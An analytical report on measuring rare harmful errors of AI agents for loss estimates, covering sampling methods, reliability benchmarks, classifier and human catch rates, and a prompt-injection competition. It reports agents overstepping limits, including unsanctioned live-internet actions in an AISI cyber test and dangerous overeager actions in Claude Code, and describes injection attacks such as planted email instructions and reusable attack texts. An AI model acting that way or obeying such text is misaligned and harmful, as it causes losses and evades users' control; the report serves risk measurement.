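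Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.5 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

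A second set of experiments is closer to agent behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. Choosing a misaligned answer on a questionnaire is still quite different from taking the action with real tools, and Jones and colleagues make a similar point.

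They also note that a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test, and that the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. Other limits they list are that they extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, always to queries from the same source, and gave no error bars for their forecasts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and their forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

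In their analysis, random noise in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the overestimates in the original paper, while a curved tail can push it either way. The dangerous case for a loss model is a rare kind of input that the test lacks, because no line or curve fitted to the other kinds can reveal the problem. Suppose 1 invoice in 50,000 is a credit note in a foreign currency, and the agent usually mishandles these. The company would receive about two a year, but a random sample of 2,000 invoices would have only a 4% chance of including one. It would be better to ask the accounts staff which unusual documents they receive, test each kind separately and weight the results by how common each kind is.

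Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main settings, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but a company that rents its model from a vendor usually can't train it this way.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling takes outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to undo the alteration:

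estimated rate = average over samples of [probability under the real model / probability under the altered model] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Angell and colleagues make a model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the altered model produces a certain harmful output 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

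They also found that rewording a request without adversarial intent could change its probability by several orders of magnitude. One request had an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4, and a paraphrase had 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one invoice is therefore a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues did use a sample of requests to predict the worst case among unseen ones, but they split paraphrases of the same 309 requests at random between the sampled and unseen sets, so the unseen requests closely resembled the sampled ones.

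Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead, and estimate probabilities as low as 1 in a billion on two small models. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16.

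Long outputs are a problem for importance sampling because each sample's weight is a product of probability ratios over all tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by only 1% at each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the differences multiply to a factor of about 21,000. A few samples with huge weights can then dominate the estimate.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare completions without altering the model. They repeatedly cut a completion at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version so that extreme completions become more common by a known amount. On a model of 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, they estimated how often it produces text that is very hard to read. They reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with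 the same number of tokens. The basic version needs only the model's completions, so it could work through a vendor's ordinary interface. But it needs a score that rises gradually toward the event, and Yang and colleagues report that the method found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

Splitting also uses a gradual score, but breaks the rare event into a chain of more likely ones:

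P(score ≥ final level) = P(score ≥ level 1) × P(score ≥ level 2, given level 1) × …

An event with a probability of 1 in a million can be split into six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each, and a thousand samples per step can be enough to estimate each probability well. At each step, the procedure discards the samples that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and varies the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this procedure to a model's internal activations, using as the score the margin by which the model ranks a chosen token above every other token. *SCARCE* (2026) instead learns the score from data, and notes a statistical drawback of setting the thresholds from the same samples used to estimate the probabilities.

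### Scoring the estimates

To compare such methods, researchers need events whose true probability they know and a rule for scoring the errors. Squared error is a poor rule for rare events. If the true rate is 1 in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of 1 in 100,000, even though the zero would remove the risk from a loss model. Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats a tenfold error the same however rare the event is, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero.

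Parulekar and Liu want a proper scoring rule, one for which reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. For a true rate q and an estimate p, theirs is

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^−α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates, and the two penalties are about equal at α = 1.5. Multiplying each loss by q^(α − 2) before averaging stops the more common events from dominating the average.

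Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with an older method, quadratic logit decomposition, which recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent. With α = 1.5, splitting did better on two of the three models and tied on the third, but with α = 2, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. Two importance-sampling methods that search over input text often returned zero for the rarest events.

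For an expected loss, the less biased estimate is better, even if a safety auditor might prefer the other. An analyst who wants a safety margin can add one openly at the end, but a bias of unknown size inside one input is hard to remove. The evidence is narrow because the models had only one to four layers and each event was a single token. At 1 in a billion, the "true" rates were themselves estimated from about four observed events.

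| Work | Models tested | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Output probabilities or many samples per query |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open-weight chat models | Model weights and a judge |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | Model weights and further training |
| Dorman and colleagues | An 8-million-parameter story model | Completions and a gradual score |
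| Parulekar and Liu | Transformers with one to four layers | Internal activations |

### What an agent's operator can use

None of these experiments estimated the rate of a harmful error in a multi-step run with tools. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they did not test it, and using it requires simulating the user.

The Jones forecast takes little compute when the failure is one known sentence, because a single pass gives the model's probabilities for that sentence. An agent can make the same wrong payment through many different sequences of tool calls, so the company would have to repeat whole runs. Running 1,000 invoices 100 times each takes 100,000 runs and still can't distinguish an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero for each invoice. If the company wants the average error rate, it would learn more by using those runs on 100,000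 different invoices. Repeated runs make more sense for a few suspicious invoices or for a single decisive step. For example, the company could save everything the agent has read up to the point where it schedules a payment, then sample only that tool call many times.

Splitting adapts better to agents, because the stages of the work can serve as levels. Suppose the agent misreads an account number in 1 run in 200, the wrong number passes an automatic check 1 time in 50, and the agent then schedules the payment without asking a clerk 1 time in 10. The combined rate is 1 wrong payment in 100,000 runs. To see 20 failures at each stage, the company needs about 4,000 full runs, 1,000 restarts from saved misreadings and 200 restarts from misreadings that passed the check. Without splitting, it would need about 2 million full runs to see 20 wrong payments.

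This calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because each probability is conditional on the stage before. If the events within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 39% of the estimate. The true uncertainty is larger because the 1,000 restarts are clustered in only 20 misreadings. The restarts must also begin from misreadings the agent actually made, because invented ones may be easier or harder for the check to catch. The result covers only this route to a wrong payment.

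Where there are no natural stages, an automatic risk score might replace them. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes earlier work that uses the agent's uncertainty at each step, or its confidence in each token, to predict whether a run will fail. But those scores predict task failure, and an agent can be fully confident while making a harmful error such as paying the wrong account. Training a new score on harmful errors is difficult because they are so rare, as Yang and colleagues point out. An error with a rate of 1 in a million supplies about one example per million runs.

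### Why an attacker breaks the estimate

All these methods average over random inputs or over the model's random choice of tokens, but a fraudster chooses the input deliberately. If one wording in a million would make the invoice agent change a supplier's bank details, it adds almost nothing to the average over ordinary invoices, but a fraudster who finds it can send it every time. Angell and colleagues' tests of paraphrases show how far a small change of wording can move the probability, even when nobody is looking for the worst wording.

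The extreme-value forecast can cover only attackers who don't learn from their results. If a fixed program generates injections, a test of 1,000 could predict how well the most effective of the next 100,000 would work. Jones and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt, although real attackers can keep revising a text until it works. *SCARCE* includes an adjustable share of adversarial use, but the analyst has to supply that share. The attack success rate in the loss equation therefore has to come from tests in which someone is trying to take over the agent.

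## Published measurements of agent errors

A company that can't afford thousands of test runs may look for an error rate in published studies. Most published tests measure task failures, because a program can easily check whether an agent finished the task. A few measure unsanctioned actions, which go beyond what the user or operator authorized, whether or not they cause a loss. Very few measure harmful errors, and those that do rarely use a denominator that fits the loss equation.

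### Agents that fail only sometimes

Two agents with the same average success rate of 80% can differ in how consistent they are. One might always complete the same 80% of tasks and fail the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents the same score, but if they attempt every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks and the second on only 33%.

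The average is enough to calculate an expected number of errors, but it hides failures that are hard to find and fix. Suppose one supplier's invoice layout makes the invoice agent pay twice in 1 run out of 5. A single test run with that layout has an 80% chance of showing no error. If the supplier sends one invoice a month, the company has a 93% chance of paying at least one invoice twice within a year.

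For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times to measure how much agents' results vary between runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents can change bookings and issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. A published task failure rate can therefore count errors in the benchmark as errors by the agent.

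The study has twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of the same task have the same outcome, the same mix and order of actions, and similar costs | Five identical runs per task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when conditions change | Tool faults injected with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, five rewordings of each instruction |
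| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | A request for a confidence rating after each run |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how seriously | A language model that judges the record of the run |

Outcome consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure can't replace a failure rate, because an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. Estimating p from five runs per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

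Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Most handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but rewording the instruction still made a large difference for many. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to zero where they could, so the variation they saw on those models came from other sources, such as rounding differences in the hardware. An agent at a normal temperature may vary more.

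Predictability affects the catch rate because, if an agent is less confident when it is wrong, the company can send its low-confidence runs to a clerk. Recent models were better at matching their average confidence to their average accuracy, but the clerk can't use that alone to decide which runs to check. They also generally got better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA.

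The safety metrics come closest to counting harmful errors. On τ-bench, the judge looked for unauthorized changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks and agents giving in to customers who tried to get around the rules. The newest models committed these violations least often, and serious violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, which matters for a company whose agent pays invoices.

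These violation rates still can't be used as harmful error rates. If an agent had no violations in any of the 130 runs of the 26 tasks, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 2.3% assuming independent runs, and 11% assuming runs of the same task always ended the same way. Both are far above the 0.1% estimated from the invoice agent's own test. The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with high-severity violations in 2% of runs gets the same score, 0.98, as one with low-severity violations in 8%, even though a high-severity violation can cost far more than four times as much money as a low-severity one.

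### Longer tasks and the constant-hazard model

Failure also depends on task length. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, summarizes this with a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. The tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, and the curve measures task failures.

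On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours may therefore still fail one in five of those that take under half an hour. The gap was smaller for earlier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. It also reported that the data were too limited to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%.

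METR (2026) changed its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline. If a task consists of many steps and failing any one of them fails the task, an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Survival analysis calls this chance the hazard rate. When it is constant, success falls like the activity of a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is the half-life:

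success rate on a task of t minutes = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on one day's work succeeds 25% of the time on two days' work. The horizon for any other success rate p is

T(p) = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord judged this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. He also drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, with one parameter instead of two. He did not formally test the fit, and he left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of tasks.

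The model fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. From its 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's 27. The mismatch is most serious for short tasks, which is where a company would want to use the model. The table compares a constant hazard with two curves that pass through both of METR's horizons, namely METR's own type of curve and the Weibull curve, a standard model in which the hazard can rise or fall over time:

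| Curve | Failure rate on a 27-minute task | Failure rate on a 5-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Log-logistic (METR's type) | 20% | 8.5% |
| Weibull | 20% | 9.5% |

For an invoice that takes a clerk five minutes, the choice of curve changes the predicted failure rate by a factor of seven or eight. METR's 80% horizon of 27 minutes also comes from a fitted curve, so it partly depends on the type of curve METR chose. An analyst who has real results from five-minute tasks should use those instead of the horizon.

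Ord later withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted Weibull curves to the data. If the hazard rate instead declines during a task, an agent that has survived the start is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just begun.

A falling hazard rate can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half, one hour. The average success rate is 72% at one hour and 41% at four hours, whereas a constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 26% at four hours. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task, because by four hours most of the hard tasks have failed and the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones.

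Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated runs to try to separate them. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a 30-minute task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on an equally risky 60-minute task. If the hazard fell during a task, the second half hour of the long task would be safer than the first, so succeeding twice on the short task would be less likely than succeeding once on the long one. Zhao compared these two probabilities in METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model.

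For all five leading models in METR's older data, the comparison suggested a hazard that rises during a task. The result was weaker in the newer data, and it disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with real people. The comparison also assumes that a task twice as long is just more of the same work, but longer tasks may be harder in other ways. Zhao regards METR's data as consistent with both readings.

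In METR's repeated runs, failures also cluster by task. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Repeating one of METR's tasks eight times therefore gives much less information than running eight different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency on GAIA and τ-bench, but they used different tasks and measures, so their result doesn't contradict this.

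### Unsanctioned actions in a cyber test

Unsanctioned actions are harder to count because someone has to read what the agent did during each run. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organizations, across 10 of the 122 runs. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, so the report gives a rate of unsanctioned actions but not of financial losses.

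Ten in 122 is 8.2% of runs, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the other models less, the overall rate would probably have been higher. The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

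Several conditions probably raised the rate. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. It had not told them to avoid using the internet in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions. A separate set of incidents at Anthropic had similar conditions. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

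Anthropic later re-enacted the most serious AISI run, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the re-enactments, compared with 0% to 13% for three newer models. Its rate fell to 13% when remarks about the risk to real people were added to its earlier reasoning. These rates are conditional on a situation that one agent had already reached, so they resemble the probabilities for later stages of a splitting calculation and provide little evidence of how often agents reach that situation. An invoice agent that can use only an email account and an accounting system may never face a comparable choice.

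### Catch rates of automatic and human review

Another input to the loss equation is the share of harmful actions that a check stops. Anthropic has published such figures for Claude Code, its programming agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, a classifier based on a language model decides instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A fast filter screens each call first, and a slower check examines only the calls that the filter flags.

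Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports two tests of the auto mode classifier on real agent actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, in which the agent had tried to help the user by doing something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. Anthropic doesn't give the number of misses, but 9 would be 17.3%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 8.2% to 30.3%.

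The true catch rate could easily be below that range. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, and classifiers usually do better on the cases they were tuned on than on new ones.

The miss rate also depends on the kind of action. In the same evaluation, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. In later tests, it missed 11% of a set of dangerous commands and, after Anthropic had strengthened it, 7% of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research. An analyst who wants a single catch rate for auto mode has to decide which of these sets most resembles the actions that would cause a loss.

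None of these figures measures how often the agent proposes dangerous actions. If 10 in every 100,000 tool calls are dangerous, a classifier that misses 17% of them lets through about 2. If 1,000 are dangerous, it lets through 170.

Counting blocked calls doesn't give an error rate, because most of them may be harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action. False alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had 26 harmless calls and each call had a 0.4% chance of being blocked. As with runs flagged by a judge, someone would have to check the blocked actions by hand and correct for harmful actions that weren't blocked.

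In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode and human reviewers. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them what the study was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%, with an exact 95% interval of about 12% to 16%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%, with an interval of about 87% to 91%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

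The testers had less to lose than an engineer working on their own company's code, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But given a catch rate of 13.6%, an analyst should not assume human approval stops most errors. If the invoice company's clerks caught 13.6% of the agent's harmful errors instead of the guessed 90%, the expected loss from errors would rise from $20,000 to about $173,000 a year. Clerks who compare each payment with a purchase order might do much better than programmers who click through permission prompts.

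The two checks tended to miss the same commands. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or 5%. If the checks had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore overstates how well the checks work together. In this study, adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also has data on harm in real use. A language model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. These figures measure harmful errors, but only as a share of flagged sessions. Calculating a rate for all sessions would require knowing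 what fraction of sessions the system flags and how many harmful ones it misses. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

### From task failure to harmful error

The table lists what each figure could contribute to a loss model.

| Figure | What it counts | Denominator | Conditions | Use in a loss model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues: low outcome consistency | Task failures | Five runs on each of 191 tasks | One software setup per benchmark, temperature zero where adjustable | Reason to repeat tests, not a rate |
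| Rabanser and colleagues: wrong charges and refunds most common | Rule violations, some of them harmful errors | Runs on 26 customer-service tasks | Language model as judge | Shows which errors to test for |
| METR: 4 h 49 min at 50%, 27 min at 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 | Task failures | Runs on software tasks, by human time | Older suite, automatic scoring | Rough task failure rate for long software tasks |
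| AISI: 10 of 122 | Unsanctioned actions | Runs on cyber ranges | Internet on, classifiers off, some faulty prompts | Stress scenario, not an ordinary error rate |
| Anthropic: 17% of 52 | Missed unsanctioned actions | Overeager actions that someone noticed | Programming, some tuning on the same cases | Catch rate for a similar classifier |
| Anthropic: 0.4% of 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | Real tool calls | Anthropic employees | Cost of delays, not losses from errors |
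| Anthropic: 13.6% and 89% of 1,053 | Dangerous commands stopped | Planted commands | Paid testers, test environment | Catch rates for human and automatic approval |
| Anthropic: 6.3% and 2.4% | Harmful errors | Flagged sessions | Users chose the mode, language model as judge | Comparison of modes, not a rate per run |

None of these sources gives the share of task failures that do damage, which an analyst would need to turn a published failure rate into a harmful error rate. Some successful runs also do damage, so the full conversion is

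harmful error rate = failure rate × share of failures that do damage + success rate × share of successes that do damage.

Suppose that 60 of the invoice agent's 2,000 test runs were task failures, and that the agent made two harmful errors. It paid the wrong supplier in one of the failed runs and made a duplicate payment in one of the 1,940 runs scored as successes. The conversion then gives 3% × 1/60 + 97% × 1/1,940 = 0.1%. An analyst who looked only at the failures would miss half of the harmful errors.

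The share of failures that do damage is very uncertain in this example. One in 60 is 1.7%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.04% to 8.9%, so its upper end is about 200 times its lower end. Multiplying a benchmark's task failure rate by this share would carry that uncertainty into the loss estimate, as well as the doubt about whether the benchmark resembles the company's invoices.

The share of failures that cause damage also depends on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues argue that a system has behaved reliably if it detects that it lacks information and hands the case to a person. Many benchmarks would score the same run as a failure because the agent didn't finish the task. If 50 of the 60 failures were requests for help, excluding them would make the damaging share 1 in 10, with no change in the agent's behavior or the company's losses.

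Pan and colleagues also call for standard categories of AI failure with severity classes. Until benchmarks report such classes, the company must collect the data itself. A clerk can read 60 failed runs and note what each would have cost. To check successful runs, the company can compare the accounts and scheduled payments after each test run with what they should contain. This would automatically catch a duplicate payment even if the agent's final message looked normal.

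## Published measurements of successful prompt injection

One public competition supports four different success rates for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, depending on what is counted. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, counting only attacks that the user could not notice, and in about 2% counting noticeable attacks too. They succeeded at least once in 35% of scenarios, and attacks that had already worked succeeded at least 50% of the time when repeated. An analyst who enters the wrong rate in the loss equation could be off by a factor of 100.

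### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. AISI, CAISI and AI developers helped design it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded.

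Each scenario started partway through a conversation between a user and an agent. The participant wrote text for one fixed place in the material the agent was about to read, such as the body of an email. The agent then took a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

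Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed the attack. They required concealment because users usually see only the final reply. A program checked the agent's tool calls for the harmful action, and a language model scored concealment in the reply from 0 to 10. Both checks applied in 32 scenarios, only the action check in seven and only the concealment check in two.

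This requirement makes the published ASR too low for a loss model, because a payment to a fraudster loses money whether or not the agent mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in about 53% of those, giving an ASR of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, dividing the ASR of 0.5% by the reply's pass rate of 23.7% gives a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. An analyst should use the rate of harmful actions as the ASR, and include in the catch rate the chance that someone reads the agent's reply in time to stop a payment.

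Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest and highest ASRs of the 13 models. Pooling all models gives these rates by type of agent:

| Setting | Scenarios | ASR | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (email, shopping, finance and similar tools) | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use (screenshots, mouse and keyboard) | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

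The scenario counts include four from a pilot round that Dziemian and colleagues left out of their main results. The invoice agent belongs in the first row, but the pooled rate averages over differences between models. Attacks succeeded more often in computer use than in tool use against both Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% compared with 8.9%) and Opus 4.5 (1.1% compared with 0.6%). The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding agents, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may have resisted attacks better in these scenarios because the material resembled their safety training. If so, the lower rate for coding may partly reflect how the organizers built the scenarios.

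More capable models aren't necessarily safer against prompt injection. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31, which is weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%.

### How far the competition's rates can be trusted

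Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against reading them as real-world attack frequencies. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote an injection, and they knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. A fraudster writing to the invoice agent would normally have to guess both. The organizers also asked vendors to turn off any filters or classifiers they normally run alongside their models.

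These conditions favor the attacker, but some attackers can still exceed the measured rate. It averages over all attempts, including rough drafts and beginners' attempts, so someone who sends only proven texts will succeed more often. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response. They submitted 67,634, and a working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure. The success rate was 3.2% across all attempts and 12.8% across submissions.

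The narrow published intervals are a separate problem. The interval for tool use is about as wide as 90,000 independent attempts would give, or roughly 5,000 in each of 18 scenarios. If attempts in the same scenario had a correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be about 51, and the interval would widen from 4.68%–4.96% to about 3.8%–5.8%. With the invoice agent's correlation of 0.07, it would be about 2.2%–7.4%.

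Attempts by the same person are also related. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results reflect the skill of a few dozen people much more than that of all 464 participants. Participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and could reuse a trick that worked on one model against another. The ranking of models is more reliable than the rates because participants saw random aliases instead of model names, most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher ASRs.

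### Reruns, transfer and templates

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again.

That result shows that some attack texts were much more likely to succeed than others. If every text had the same 0.5% chance of success against Opus 4.5, only about 0.5% of the reruns would have succeeded. The observed rate of 50% implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the outcomes of two presentations of the same text. An attacker who finds a working text can therefore reuse it. It would be worth rerunning the invoice company's three successful injections, say 20 times each, to find out whether they work reliably or succeeded by chance.

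The reruns also tested whether attacks transfer, meaning that a text that worked on one model works on another. The direction mattered:

| Model on which the attacks had worked | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
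| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Across the whole set, Qwen3 VL was the most vulnerable model, at 53%, and Opus 4.5 the least, at 2.5%. At least 22 of Opus 4.5's roughly 67 failures came from the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against it, so its rate for attacks that had originally succeeded against other models was at most about 1.7%. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, had a rate of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much higher than the competition's attack success rates because every text in the set had already succeeded at least once.

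A company that tests its agent with attacks written for a weak model can easily get a reassuring result. Dziemian and colleagues published, with their test software, 95 attacks on Qwen that had not transferred to any closed-source model. If the invoice company ran those 95 against an agent built on one of those closed-source models, it would expect few or no successes. That result would give little or no evidence of how often an attacker who had worked on the model directly would succeed.

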